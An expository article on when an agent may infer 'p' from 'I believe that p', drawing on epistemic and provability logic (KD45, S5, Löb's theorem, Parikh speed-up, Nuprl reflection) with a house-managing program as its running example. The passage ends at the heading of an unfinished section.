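# Inferring "p" from "I believe that p": when an agent can safely trust its own reasoning

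## The rule and the terms needed to state it

An agent that can form beliefs about its own beliefs can reason from "I believe that p" to "p". Although anyone who believes that p already takes p to be true, this step can change what an agent believes if the agent stores sentences and derives new ones by fixed rules. In some agents it changes nothing, in others it adds false beliefs, and an agent that knows it reasons this way can end up believing every sentence of its language. Most of the exact results come from epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, and from provability logic, which studies what formal theories can prove about their own proofs. Philosophers have also studied the inference, asking whether a person may rely on her own judgement without first checking it.

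### An agent that reads its own log

In one example, a program manages a house. Its knowledge base stores sentences that it treats as settled and uses as premises, and its deduction engine derives further sentences from them. It also has a description of itself, which includes the sentence "If my log shows that I accepted a sentence, I believe that sentence." The program finds in its log that it accepted "the door is locked" at ten o'clock. It applies the description and deduces "I believe the door is locked". Then it adds "the door is locked" to its knowledge base.

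That last step uses the belief-to-knowledge rule, which lets an agent that has derived "I believe φ" add φ to its knowledge base. The agent can then use "the door is locked" as a premise in any plan. Unless it also records where its premises came from, it can't distinguish this one from a premise it got by testing the bolt.

*The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge* (Haas, 1983) describes a robot that gets as far as deducing "I believe that p". The robot stores its beliefs as sentences in memory. To find John's phone number, it searches for any sentence of the form "John's phone number is n", and the search returns "John's phone number is 5766". The robot automatically records what the search returned and the time interval in which it ran. It also has a general premise that it believed whatever such a search returned at the time. It therefore infers that it believed, during that interval,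 that John's number is 5766. If the search returns nothing, the robot argues by contradiction that it does not know the number, since the search would have found any belief of that form.

Haas attached a date to every belief. The date matters in the door example because the log entry supports "I believed at ten that the door was locked", and somebody may have unlocked it at eleven. The logics below mostly leave time out and treat the agent's beliefs as fixed while it reasons about them.

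### Belief, knowledge and provability

Epistemic logicians write Bφ for "the agent believes that φ" and Kφ for "the agent knows that φ", where φ can be any sentence. Bφ is itself a sentence, so either operator can be applied to it. For example, BBφ means that the agent believes that it believes φ.

The usual account of when such sentences are true goes back to a 1962 book by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. On this account, an agent knows φ when φ is true in every possible world (a complete way things might be) compatible with its information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates this with Zoe, who hears a hen clucking in a yard she cannot see. She knows there is a hen, but she does not know whether there is also a dog that never barks, because she cannot tell the worlds with such a dog from the worlds without one.

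Galema (2025), in *Explicit belief, Justification terms and Quasi-consistent evidence*, explains that belief works the same way with a different set of worlds, the ones that the agent thinks may be the actual one. The set for knowledge must include the actual world, so whatever an agent knows is true, but the set for belief may leave it out. If the door agent wrongly believes that the door is locked, the door is locked in every world in its set, and the actual world is not among them. A true belief may also fall short of knowledge. Haas's example is a man who predicts that a 30-to-1 horse will win and is right by luck. Despite its name, a knowledge base need not contain knowledge in this sense, and its sentences can be false.

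Possible worlds have a drawback as a model of machines or people, which is that the agent must believe all the logical consequences of its beliefs. If φ is true in all the agent's worlds, so is everything that follows from φ. Haas objects that a mathematics teacher should not assume this of students who have just accepted the axiom of choice but have not seen the proof that it implies every set can be well-ordered. *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (Konolige, 1984) offered a model closer to the door agent. In it, an agent has an initial set of beliefs in some internal language and a deduction process that derives some of their consequences, though not necessarily all. The agent believes what the process produces, and limits on time or memory can be part of the process. On this reading, the knowledge base supplies the initial beliefs, and the belief-to-knowledge rule is one more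 rule the process may apply.

Provability logic replaces belief with something more exact, provability in a formal theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The formula □φ means "φ is provable in T". Gödel showed how to give every formula and every proof a code number, so □φ can be written as a statement of arithmetic, which says that some number codes a correct proof of φ from T's axioms. T can then prove things about what T proves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) uses the logician Raymond Smullyan's observation that a reasoner who believes propositions and a system that proves them are exactly parallel, so results about one carry over to the other.

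When □ replaces B, the "agent" believes every theorem of T, including those whose proofs are too long for any physical machine to reach. The logician also can no longer choose the laws of belief. With B, one can stipulate that the agent is consistent, or that it is always right, and study what follows, whereas arithmetic already determines which of these laws T can prove for □.

### Four principles that are easy to confuse

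The belief-to-knowledge rule has three close relatives. Two of them are stated in nearly the same words.

| Principle | Form | With the door |
|---|---|---|
| Necessitation | From a derived φ, infer Bφ | Having derived "the door is locked", the agent adds "I believe the door is locked" |
| Belief-to-knowledge rule | From a derived Bφ, with no open assumptions, add φ to the knowledge base | Having derived "I believe the door is locked", the agent adds "the door is locked" |
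| Self-trust schema | Bφ → φ, as an axiom for every sentence φ | "If I believe the door is locked, then it is locked" |
| Belief in the schema | B(Bφ → φ) | "I believe that if I believe the door is locked, then it is locked" |

Necessitation lets an agent that has derived φ infer Bφ. This inference is correct if believing φ consists in having derived it. In arithmetic, a proof is a finite object that even a weak theory can check line by line, so whenever T proves φ, T can also prove that a proof of φ exists. No similar mechanism supports the belief-to-knowledge rule, which infers φ from Bφ. An agent may derive Bφ indirectly, from a log entry or a general fact about how it works, and that derivation need not contain a derivation of φ.

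The self-trust schema supplies one axiom for each sentence of the language, including false sentences and sentences on which the agent has no opinion. One such axiom is "If I believe the garage is on fire, the garage is on fire." Together, the axioms amount to a claim that the agent has no false beliefs. An agent with only the rule makes no claim about the garage until it derives that it believes something about the garage. The formula B(Bφ → φ) describes the agent's opinion of itself, so it can be true even when a broken sensor has given the agent false beliefs.

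### Why the rule is weaker than the axiom

An agent with the schema can do everything that the rule allows, because once it has derived Bφ, it can combine this with Bφ → φ to get φ. The schema also allows inferences that the rule does not. Suppose the owner tells the agent that the door is not locked. With the schema, the agent can use the contrapositive to conclude "I do not believe the door is locked" without looking at its log. The rule does not allow this, because it applies only to a line of the form Bφ that the agent has already derived. The difference is large in Peano arithmetic, where adding the rule gives no new theorems, but □φ → φ is provable, by Löb's theorem, only for those φ that are already provable.

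The rule yields the whole self-trust schema if the agent may use it inside a supposition. In a conditional proof, a reasoner proves "if A then C" by assuming A, deriving C, and then dropping the assumption. Here the agent assumes Bφ, applies the rule to derive φ, and drops the assumption, which proves Bφ → φ. The argument doesn't depend on which sentence φ is, so the agent can prove every instance of the schema this way.

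In practice, this mistake could be easy to miss. The agent is planning for tomorrow and supposes that the hall camera will report a locked door. According to its self-description, it believes what the camera reports, so under the supposition it derives "I believe the door is locked". It applies the rule to get "the door is locked", then drops the supposition. It now holds the conditional "if the camera reports a locked door, the door is locked", which treats the camera as infallible, without having any evidence about the camera.

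This is why the rule includes the clause "with no open assumptions". Necessitation needs the same clause, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* restricts it to derivations without assumptions. Otherwise one could assume φ, infer Bφ and conclude φ → Bφ, for example that if the door is locked, I believe that it is. Accepting this for every φ would amount to claiming to believe all truths.

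### The modal axioms

Logicians compare systems of belief by which of a few standard axioms they include. They call these modal axioms because modal logic studies operators such as B, K and □. The axioms' names are historical, and the axiom K is unrelated to the knowledge operator K.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| K | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | An agent that believes "if φ then ψ" and believes φ also believes ψ |
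| T | Bφ → φ | Whatever the agent believes is true |
| D | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | The agent never believes both a sentence and its negation |
| 4 | Bφ → BBφ | If the agent believes φ, it believes that it believes φ |
| 5 | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | If the agent does not believe φ, it believes that it does not |

Axiom T for belief is another name for the self-trust schema. Most logicians accept T for knowledge but reject it for belief, where they use D instead, the axiom that an agent never believes both a sentence and its negation. D is weaker than T because an agent whose beliefs are all true must satisfy D, but an agent can satisfy D and still have false beliefs.

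Axioms 4 and 5 concern the agent's beliefs about its own beliefs, and both are idealisations. Haas pointed out that if 4 holds without limit, someone who believes that snow is white also believes that he believes it, and so on, until by the five-hundredth step the sentence he believes is too long for anyone to read. He preferred to say that the agent can find out what it believes when it has a reason to look. Ahrenbach considers the knowledge version of 5 plainly false of human beings. It fits Haas's robot better, because the robot's search of its memory always finishes, and if the search doesn't find a belief, the robot can conclude that it doesn't hold it.

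Axiom 5 leads an agent to trust its own beliefs. If an agent satisfies K and 5 and necessitation applies to it, then B(Bφ → φ) holds for every φ, meaning the agent believes that if it believes φ, φ is true. If the agent believes φ, it also believes Bφ → φ, since a conditional follows from its own consequent. If it does not believe φ, then by 5 it believes ¬Bφ, and Bφ → φ follows from that because a conditional with a false antecedent counts as true. This argument does not assume that the agent is reliable. Ahrenbach notes that B(Bφ → φ) is a theorem of a well-known logic of knowledge and belief by Kraus and Lehmann, in which beliefs can still be false.

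With □ in place of B, Peano arithmetic proves K and 4 for its own provability, but it does not prove T in general. D amounts to the statement that the theory is consistent, which a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Axiom 5 fails for the same reason. Since the theory does not prove a contradiction, 5 would require it to prove that it does not, and so to prove its own consistency.

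### Soundness and admissibility

A system is sound if everything it derives is true. This is a demanding standard for an agent with a door sensor, and a much weaker one is enough for some purposes. A Σ1 sentence states that a number with some property exists, where a machine can check in finitely many steps whether any given number has the property. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (Visser and Zoethout, 2018) gives the formal definition. The relevant example here is "a proof of φ exists", since a machine can search for a proof by testing each number in turn to see whether it codes one. A system is Σ1-sound if every Σ1 sentence it derives is true, which means that whenever it derives that such a search would succeed, the search would in fact succeed.

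Consistency does not guarantee even this much. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1". The enlarged theory proves that Peano arithmetic contains a proof of 0 = 1, but no search will find one.

For the door agent, the corresponding property is accurate self-report: when it derives "I believe φ", it does believe φ. The property would fail if the log contained a wrong entry, or one that was correct when made but records a belief the agent has since dropped. If the sensor wrongly shows a locked door and the agent accepts the reading, the property still holds, because "I believe the door is locked" accurately reports a false belief.

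A rule is admissible in a system if adding it yields no new theorems. *Normal proofs and tableaux for the Font-Rius tetravalent modal logic* (2023) distinguishes this from a stronger property, derivability. A rule is derivable if its conclusion can be derived from its premises using the system's other rules. The self-trust schema makes the belief-to-knowledge rule derivable. Without the schema, the rule may still be admissible, if the system never derives Bφ without also deriving φ. This can change when the agent learns something. For example, if a log entry is added as a new premise, the agent may derive "I believe the door is locked" but have no way to derive "the door is locked" without the rule.

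The rule has other names in other fields. *Normalization for Fitch-Style Modal Calculi* (2022) calls it denecessitation and proves for certain modal systems that □A is provable exactly when A is. In the study of arithmetic, it is called Parikh's rule. In theories of truth, where "it is true that" replaces "I believe that", it is called truth elimination.

### Three senses of "safe"

Calling the rule safe may mean that the agent could have derived every output without it, that its outputs are true, or that its outputs are good to act on.

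An agent can have any of these without the others. Suppose "the door is locked" is already in the knowledge base and is false. The rule writes the sentence there again, so its output is false and adds nothing new. If instead the agent has lost the sentence in a memory clean-up, but the log still shows it and the door is locked, the rule adds something new and true.

Whether a belief is true also does not determine whether an agent should act on it. A sensor stuck on "locked" is right whenever the door happens to be locked, but an agent that treats its reading as settled has no reason to try the handle, even on the night the door is open. Conversely, if a sensor errs once in ten thousand readings and an unlocked door would do the household little harm, acting on its readings can be a sensible policy, even on the one evening when the reading is wrong.

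## When the rule adds nothing

Suppose the program that manages the house counts as believing only what its knowledge base contains or what its deduction engine can derive from it. If the program derives "I believe the door is locked", and this report is true, then "the door is locked" was already in the knowledge base or derivable by the engine. The belief-to-knowledge rule therefore adds only a sentence that the program could have had without it.

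A long derivation may use the belief-to-knowledge rule many times, and a later use may depend on the output of an earlier one. Such a derivation yields nothing new either, because the uses can be removed one at a time, starting with the earliest. All the lines before the earliest use come from the program's other rules, so those rules suffice to derive the report "I believe φ". If the report is true, they also suffice to derive φ. That derivation of φ can replace the step that used the belief-to-knowledge rule, which leaves one fewer use. Repeating this removes every use and leaves the last line unchanged.

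The argument assumes that the program's self-reports are accurate and that it believes only what it can derive. The beliefs need not be true, so the rule may yield a false sentence, but only one that the program already believed.

### The argument in arithmetic

For a formal theory T such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the rule goes from □φ, "φ is provable in T", to φ. What T "believes" is what T proves, so its beliefs cannot go beyond its proofs. The only other thing the argument needs is that T's statements of the form □φ are true, and Σ1-soundness guarantees this:

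1. Suppose T proves □φ.
2. □φ is a Σ1 sentence, which states that some number codes a T-proof of φ.
3. T is Σ1-sound, so □φ is true, and there is a number n that codes a T-proof of φ.
4. Decoding n gives a finite list of formulas that ends in φ, in which each formula is an axiom of T or follows from earlier ones by T's rules.
5. So T proves φ.

Harrison (1995) gives this argument in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, but calls the property 1-consistency. The argument also shows how to find the proof by searching through the numbers. The search is certain to end, though it may take very long.

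Harrison adds a version with two theories. If S proves that T proves φ, and S is Σ1-sound, then T does prove φ. T itself may prove many false statements, because the argument only needs S to be right about which proofs exist.

All of PA's axioms are true of the whole numbers, so PA is Σ1-sound and gains no theorems from the rule. However, by Löb's theorem, PA cannot prove this about itself.

### Why consistency is not enough

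The rule can make a consistent theory inconsistent. An example is PA with the false axiom "PA proves 0 = 1". This theory is consistent if PA is, since otherwise PA could refute the axiom and so prove its own consistency. Logicians call the theory PA + ¬Con(PA), where Con(PA) is the statement that no number codes a PA-proof of ⊥, a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1.

The enlarged theory contains all of PA's axioms and can prove that it does. From the new axiom, it therefore proves that some number codes a proof of ⊥ from its own axioms. This is □⊥, where □ means provability in the enlarged theory. The rule then gives ⊥, from which every sentence follows.

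Without the rule, the flaw in this theory would be hard to notice. For each particular number, the theory proves that the number does not code a PA-proof of ⊥, because PA can check this. It also proves that some number does. No finite set of these theorems is contradictory, so a reasoner could go through its proofs one by one and never find an inconsistency. It would only have a false belief about what PA proves. Adding the rule makes the theory inconsistent, because the reasoner can then infer ⊥ from that belief.

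The contradiction may also take more than one step to appear. Suppose we add to PA only the false axiom "PA proves that PA proves ⊥". One use of the rule gives "PA proves ⊥", which is false but still consistent with PA. A second use gives ⊥. An agent could therefore use the rule once, check its beliefs for contradictions, find none, and then derive a contradiction the next time it uses the rule.

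In the house, a corrupted log entry can have the same effect. If the log shows that the program accepted 0 = 1, the program derives "I believe that 0 = 1". As long as it only records this as a fact about itself, it can keep locking doors correctly.

### Shorter proofs

A proof that a proof exists can be far shorter than the proof itself. According to Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, the logician Rohit Parikh described in 1971 theorems A of PA whose shortest proof is much longer than the shortest proof of "PA proves A". The longer proof's length can exceed any primitive recursive function of the shorter proof's length. Primitive recursive functions, which include powers and towers of powers, are those a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before each loop starts. Parikh extended the result to iterated statements such as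 "PA proves that PA proves A".

The question came up again on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics, where Arthan (2007), in *Reflection Principles and Proof Speed-up*, asked whether there was any theoretical reason to think that inferring P from "P is provable" could shorten proofs. Solovay (2007), in a reply with the same title, gave an example he called well known. It uses the function J with J(0) = 0 and J(n+1) = 2 to the power J(n). Its values begin 0, 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and the next has 19,729 digits. Gödel's method of self-reference yields a sentence Φ which states that Φ has no proof in PA with a code number below J(1000).

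Solovay first shows that PA has a short proof of "PA proves Φ". If Φ has a proof with a code number below J(1000), then PA proves Φ. If it does not, PA can establish this by checking every number below J(1000), and the record of those checks is a proof of Φ with a code number below J(1010). PA therefore proves Φ in both cases. PA can carry out this reasoning in a proof with a code number below J(10), because the proof only has to describe the checks, not perform them.

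Φ itself has no short proof. If it had a proof with a code number below J(1000), checking that proof within PA would give a proof that Φ is false, and PA would be inconsistent. So every proof of Φ has a code number of at least J(1000). Written in binary, such a number has more than J(999) digits, too many for any physical machine to store. With the rule, Φ can be proved by adding one line to the short proof of "PA proves Φ".

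J can be replaced with much faster-growing functions. Solovay's general statement covers every function f that is provably total in PA, meaning that some program computes f and PA proves that the program halts on every input. For a theorem Φ, let n be the code number of the smallest proof of Φ, and let m be the code number of the smallest proof of "PA proves Φ". Then for each such f, there is a theorem Φ with n > f(m).

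So "adds nothing new" must refer to what follows in principle. A machine that reasons in PA can derive Φ in an afternoon with the rule, but would never reach it without the rule. If we counted the machine as believing only what it has time to derive, the rule would give it a new belief. The safety argument would then no longer apply, because "a proof of Φ exists" would not mean that the machine believes Φ in that sense.

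### The rule in a theorem prover

Arthan's example of a system with such a rule was Nuprl, a program that helps users build formal proofs in a constructive type theory, a logic in which proofs also yield programs. Its designers wanted the rule to speed it up. Nuprl descends from an earlier prover called LCF, in which every theorem, however it was found, must be derived using a small set of primitive inference rules. Users can write programs that combine these rules, and a mistake in such a program can make a proof attempt fail but cannot produce a false theorem. The drawback is that the computer has to carry out every primitive step. Harrison explains that this was especially burdensome in Nuprl because its logic has well over a hundred primitive rules and the system stores each proof as a tree.

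The belief-to-knowledge rule lets the user skip the primitive steps. The user writes a fast procedure for deciding some class of formulas and proves once, inside the prover, that every formula the procedure accepts is provable. Whenever the procedure accepts φ, the user obtains "φ is provable" and applies the rule to get φ. One of Harrison's examples concerns formulas built only from variables and "if and only if". Stanisław Leśniewski showed in 1929 that such a formula is provable exactly when each variable occurs in it an even number of times. A user who has proved this inside the prover can establish such a formula by counting the occurrences of each variable.

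A problem arises when the proofs that the system reasons about can also use the rule. The predicate "provable" describes proofs by the original rules. If a single predicate also covered proofs by the new rule and obeyed the usual laws of provability, the system would be inconsistent, by Löb's theorem. Nuprl's designers therefore worked with levels. A 1986 proposal used an infinite sequence of logics, in which the rule connects statements about provability at one level to the logic at the level below. *The semantics of reflected proof* (Allen, Constable and colleagues, 1990) instead used one logic, with a single type of proof that can refer to proofs of the same type. In this version, as Harrison describes it, each use of the rule carries a number, and any use inside the proof it refers to must carry a smaller number. Allen and colleagues showed that every such proof reduces to one that uses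 only primitive rules, so in Nuprl too the rule proves nothing that the other rules could not.

Harrison doubted that the gain in speed would matter much in practice. He knew of no theorem from ordinary mathematics that behaves like Φ, and of no practical applications of Nuprl's rule. A prover restricted to primitive steps can check that two long sums contain the same terms in a different order in the same time as a direct comparison, up to a constant factor. Users of HOL, the prover he worked with, spent most of their time thinking of a proof, and few had to wait for the computer. In *Metatheory and reflection* (1996), he still expected direct execution of verified programs to help considerably in some cases, such as arithmetical calculation. Barzilay, Allen and Constable later built a working version in *Practical Reflection in Nuprl* (2003) and used it to formalise Tarski's theorem that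 a language of this kind cannot define its own truth predicate. Parikh's result guarantees that the rule saves an enormous amount of work for some theorems, but it gives no reason to expect that a working mathematician will need one of them.

### When beliefs go beyond proofs

So far, the agent could derive everything it believed. We can drop this assumption by replacing "provable" with a stronger notion. A Π1 sentence states that every number has a certain property, which a machine can check for any given number. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. Con(PA) is another, since it states that every number fails to code a PA-proof of ⊥.

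A sentence is 1-provable in PA if it follows from PA's axioms together with all the true Π1 sentences. No machine can list exactly these truths, so 1-provability, unlike ordinary provability, has no mechanical procedure that confirms every case. But PA can define 1-provability and can prove certain sentences to be 1-provable. *Axiomatizing provable n-provability* (Kolmakov and Beklemishev, 2018) characterizes these sentences, which are the ones an agent obtains if it reasons in PA, derives "φ is 1-provable", and applies the rule to get φ.

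For example, the rule yields Con(PA), which PA alone cannot prove. If PA is consistent, then Con(PA) is a true Π1 sentence, so it is one of the extra axioms and is trivially 1-provable. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including Con(PA). PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "Con(PA) is 1-provable" without determining which case holds, and the rule then gives Con(PA).

The same reasoning shows that □ψ → ψ is 1-provable for every sentence ψ, where □ is ordinary provability in PA. If PA proves ψ, then ψ is 1-provable, and so is the conditional. If PA does not prove ψ, then "no number codes a proof of ψ" is a true Π1 sentence that refutes □ψ, so the conditional is again 1-provable. An agent that satisfies axiom 5 comes to believe Bφ → φ for much the same reason, since it can use the fact that it does not believe φ, just as a 1-proof can use the fact that PA does not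 prove ψ.

Logicians call the self-trust schema □ψ → ψ local reflection when □ stands for provability in a given theory. Adding it to PA produces a stronger theory, PA₁, but the □ in the new axioms still refers to provability in PA. Adding local reflection for PA₁ then gives PA₂, and so on. Logicians also study this procedure as a way to extend trust in a theory. PA_ω combines all the finite stages, and the process continues with PA_ω+1. The subscripts are ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The ordinal ε0 (epsilon-zero) is the smallest one greater than every member of the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. It measures the strength of PA in other respects too, and Gerhard Gentzen's proof that PA is consistent used induction up to ε0.

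Kolmakov and Beklemishev proved that the sentences PA proves to be 1-provable are exactly the theorems of PA_ε0. How many rounds of reflection the rule yields depends on the strength of the theory that derives the reports. It yields a single round if the reports come from elementary arithmetic, a weak theory that has exponentiation but allows induction only for formulas with bounded quantifiers. A still stronger notion of provability, n-provability, adds as axioms the true sentences with up to n alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is", starting with "for every".

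| What the agent derives | What the rule then gives |
|---|---|
| PA proves "φ is provable in PA" | The theorems of PA, some with much shorter proofs |
| Elementary arithmetic proves "φ is 1-provable in PA" | PA with one round of local reflection |
| PA proves "φ is 1-provable in PA" | PA with ε0 rounds of local reflection |
| PA proves "φ is n-provable in PA", for some n | PA with uniform reflection, which covers formulas about an arbitrary number as well as single sentences |

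Kolmakov and Beklemishev credit the last row to unpublished work by Mingzhong Cai. They also found that the rule still shortens proofs when its outputs are already available as theorems. Elementary arithmetic with one round of local reflection proves a sentence exactly when elementary arithmetic alone proves that the sentence is 1-provable in elementary arithmetic. But for one series of sentences, the proofs of 1-provability grow only polynomially, while the direct proofs grow roughly like an exponential tower of twos that gains a level with each sentence.

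In these cases the agent's reports are accurate, and the rule still adds something. The house program would be in a similar position if we counted it as believing whatever its camera module accepts, even though the module never writes to the knowledge base. From a description of the module, the program might correctly derive "I believe the door is locked" while nothing in its knowledge base implies that the door is locked. The rule would copy this existing belief into the knowledge base, where the deduction engine could use it for the first time. Whether the copied sentence is true depends on the camera. For 1-provability, by contrast, everything the rule adds is true, because PA's own axioms are true and the extra axioms are true by definition.

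### Reports computed from the knowledge base

One can also design an agent so that it never derives a belief report without having the belief. Lakemeyer and Levesque, in *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds*, do this for agents with limited reasoning power. Their agent has beliefs at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, depending on how much reasoning it does. At level 0 it draws only very simple conclusions from its knowledge base, and each further level allows one more round of resolution, a rule that combines "p or q" and "not p or r" into "q or r". If the knowledge base contains "the alarm is on or the door is locked" and "the alarm is off or the door is locked", the agent does not believe at level 0 that the door is locked, but does at level 1.

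This agent answers a question about its own beliefs by working out what it believes from its knowledge base, not by looking for a log entry. Suppose the question, asked at level 1, contains the phrase "I believe at level 1 that the door is locked". The procedure determines whether the agent has that belief and replaces the phrase with "true" or "false". Once every such phrase has been replaced, the question is an ordinary one about the world. For a fixed level and a short question, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the knowledge base, provided that each stored sentence is short. Lakemeyer and Levesque prove that the agent believes at a given level that it believes φ at that level exactly when it does believe φ at that level. This makes it what Smullyan called a stable reasoner, and the belief-to-knowledge rule adds nothing.

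This deprives the agent of the kind of shortcut that Parikh found in PA, where a short proof can establish that an enormous proof exists. At level 0, the agent has no opinion on whether it would believe at level 1 that the door is locked, because finding out would require the work of level 1. In general, unless it already believes φ, it does not believe that more effort would lead it to φ.

The guarantee also depends on what the knowledge base may contain. Lakemeyer and Levesque allow only sentences about the world, not about the agent's own beliefs. This excludes the house program's premise that it believes whatever its log shows it accepted. A program that keeps this premise can derive a report of a belief without checking whether it still has that belief, and such a report is only as reliable as the log.

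## What the rule does when beliefs can be false

A true report "I believe φ" may guarantee that φ was available without the rule, but it does not guarantee that φ is true. This doesn't matter for PA, whose theorems are all true, but it matters for a program that relies on a door sensor, which can be wrong.

### KD45 and S5

Epistemic logicians usually describe a fallible but otherwise ideal agent with the logic KD45, which consists of the axioms K, D, 4 and 5 together with necessitation. A KD45 agent is never mistaken about what it believes, but its beliefs about the door may be false. S5, the usual logic of knowledge, replaces D with the stronger axiom T, so the two logics differ only in whether the agent can be wrong.

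In a model of either logic, each possible world has a set of worlds that the agent would think possible if that world were the actual one. Logicians say that a world "sees" the worlds in its set. Bφ is true at a world if φ is true at every world it sees. The axioms restrict which worlds see which:

- D requires every world to see at least one world.
- 4 requires that if w sees v and v sees u, then w sees u.
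- 5 requires that if w sees both v and u, then v sees u.
- T requires every world to see itself.

In the condition for 5, u can be the same world as v. Any world that another world sees must therefore also see itself.

### An accurate report of a false belief

Two worlds are enough to model a false belief. Let p be "the door is locked". The door is unlocked at the actual world, w, and locked at the other world, v. Only v is accessible from either world. This relation satisfies the conditions for D, 4 and 5 but violates the condition for T, because w is not accessible from itself.

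| Sentence | At w, the actual world | At v |
|---|---|---|
| p | False | True |
| Bp | True | True |
| BBp | True | True |
| Bp → p | False | True |
| B(Bp → p) | True | True |

At w, the agent believes that the door is locked, and it believes that it believes this. If it derives "I believe the door is locked", that statement is true. The rule then adds the false statement "the door is locked" to the knowledge base.

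Further reflection would not reveal the mistake. The same worlds are accessible from both worlds, so the agent has exactly the same beliefs at both, including beliefs about its own beliefs. Any test of the agent's beliefs alone would give the same result whether or not the door was locked, so the agent has to check the bolt.

### Why a KD45 agent reports its beliefs accurately

KD45 proves B(Bφ → φ) for every φ, by the earlier argument from axiom 5. Axiom K gives B(Bφ → φ) → (BBφ → Bφ), so KD45 also proves BBφ → Bφ. This means that an agent that believes it believes φ also believes φ, which makes every KD45 agent a stable reasoner. Neither proof uses D, so both results also hold for agents with inconsistent beliefs. *Simplified Kripke semantics for K45-like Godel modal logics and its axiomatic extensions* (2021) proves both even for a logic in which sentences can be partly true and "either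 Bφ or ¬Bφ" cannot be assumed.

The rule is therefore safe for a KD45 agent in the sense that it never adds a new belief, but its conclusions can be false.

### How the rule turns KD45 into S5

The agent can also apply the rule to reports that follow from logic alone. KD45 proves B(Bp → p), so any agent that reasons in KD45 can derive "I believe that if I believe the door is locked, it is locked". The rule then gives Bp → p, which is not a theorem of KD45 because it is false at w in the two-world model. The rule is therefore not admissible in KD45.

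The same derivation works for every sentence φ, so the rule yields the entire self-trust schema, which is axiom T. Adding T to KD45 gives S5. The rule adds nothing beyond S5, because it is already derivable from T. Closing KD45 under the rule therefore produces exactly S5, a logic in which the agent's beliefs cannot be false.

A designer might try to avoid this by letting the agent use the rule only on theorems. Schechter, in *Supervaluationism, Modal Logic, and Weakly Classical Logic*, calls a rule with this restriction a rule of proof, as opposed to a rule of inference, which applies to any premises. The restriction would stop the agent from inferring "the door is locked" from its log, but the agent could still derive T by applying the rule to the theorem B(Bφ → φ).

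With T, the agent can no longer describe its own mistakes. If the owner tells it that the door is unlocked, it concludes by contraposition that it does not believe the door is locked, even though its log records that belief. The sentence "I believe the door is locked, and it is not" is a contradiction in S5, but in KD45 it consistently describes a mistaken agent, although the agent cannot believe it of itself at the time.

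### Logics in which the rule is admissible

Axiom 5 is responsible for this failure. The weakest of these logics has only axiom K and necessitation, and logicians call it K as well. The rule is admissible there, as one can show by adding a world to a model:

1. Suppose the logic K does not prove φ. Then φ is false at some world w in some model.
2. Add a new world u that sees only w, and let no world see u.
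3. Whether a sentence is true at w depends only on w and the worlds reachable from it. Since u is not among them, φ is still false at w.
4. Since u sees w, □φ is false at u, so K does not prove □φ.

So whenever K proves □φ, it also proves φ. The argument also works for K4, which adds axiom 4, if u also sees every world that w sees. The same construction works for GL, the logic of provability in PA, which adds Löb's theorem to K as the axiom □(□φ → φ) → □φ. The relevant models of GL have finitely many worlds, satisfy the condition for 4, and contain no world that sees itself. Adding u preserves all three properties. *On Some Syntactic Properties of the Modalized Heyting Calculus* (2016) uses a similar construction, with algebras in place of worlds, to prove the rule admissible in another extension of K4.

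In KD45 one cannot always add a world u that sees a given world w. If u saw w, axiom 5 would require w to see itself, and then Bp → p could not be false at w. Schechter proves that, for a large class of logics including these, the rule is admissible only if some class of models that characterises the logic lets one find or add, for any given world, a world that sees it, without changing what is reachable from the given world. In KD45, no world sees a world where the agent has a false belief, so the agent never considers it possible that it is wrong. If Bφ is a theorem, φ holds in all the worlds the agent might consider possible, but the actual world may not be one of them.

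| Logic | Effect of adding the rule |
|---|---|
| K, K4, KD, KD4, GL | No new theorems |
| K5, K45, KD45 | The logic becomes S5 |
| S4 (K, T and 4), S5 | No new theorems, because T already makes the rule derivable |

In K, the new world can access worlds in several models at once. This proves the stronger result that if K proves □φ ∨ □ψ, then it proves φ or it proves ψ. Williamson (1992), in *An alternative rule of disjunction in modal logic*, attributes this idea to Lemmon and Scott and notes that it fails in a large family of logics, including S5. For example, S5 proves "either I believe p, or I believe that I do not believe p", but it proves neither p nor "I do not believe p". So although the rule is harmless in S5 when the agent derives a single report, the agent cannot use it to choose between two reports when it has derived only that one of them is true.

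### How belief can collapse into knowledge

Belief can also become infallible without the rule, if a designer describes belief and knowledge together. Let the operator K satisfy S5 and the operator B satisfy KD45, and add two principles that connect them. Kφ → Bφ means that the agent believes whatever it knows. Bφ → BKφ means that whenever the agent believes something, it also believes that it knows it. An agent of this kind takes its beliefs for knowledge, much as an agent with the belief-to-knowledge rule does when it adds them to its knowledge base. Wampler-Doty, in *Introducing a Logic of False Lemmas*, gives a proof that belief and knowledge then coincide. In outline:

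1. Suppose the agent does not know φ, so ¬Kφ.
2. By axiom 5 for knowledge, K¬Kφ.
3. The agent believes whatever it knows, so B¬Kφ.
4. By D, it does not also believe the opposite, so ¬BKφ.
5. If it believed φ, it would believe that it knew φ. So ¬Bφ.

An agent that does not know φ therefore does not believe φ either, which is equivalent to Bφ → Kφ. Since an agent can know only what is true, all its beliefs are true.

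The door example shows that step 2 is too strong. The agent wrongly believes that the door is locked, so it does not know this. By axiom 5, it must know that it does not know, although its beliefs are exactly those it would have if the door were locked. Hintikka rejected axiom 5 for knowledge. He was also reluctant to accept Bφ → BKφ, because new evidence can overturn a belief. Joseph Halpern proposed blocking step 3 instead, by applying Kφ → Bφ only to sentences that do not mention knowledge or belief. He offered this as one solution among several, and thought the right choice depended on the application.

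### Stalnaker's repair

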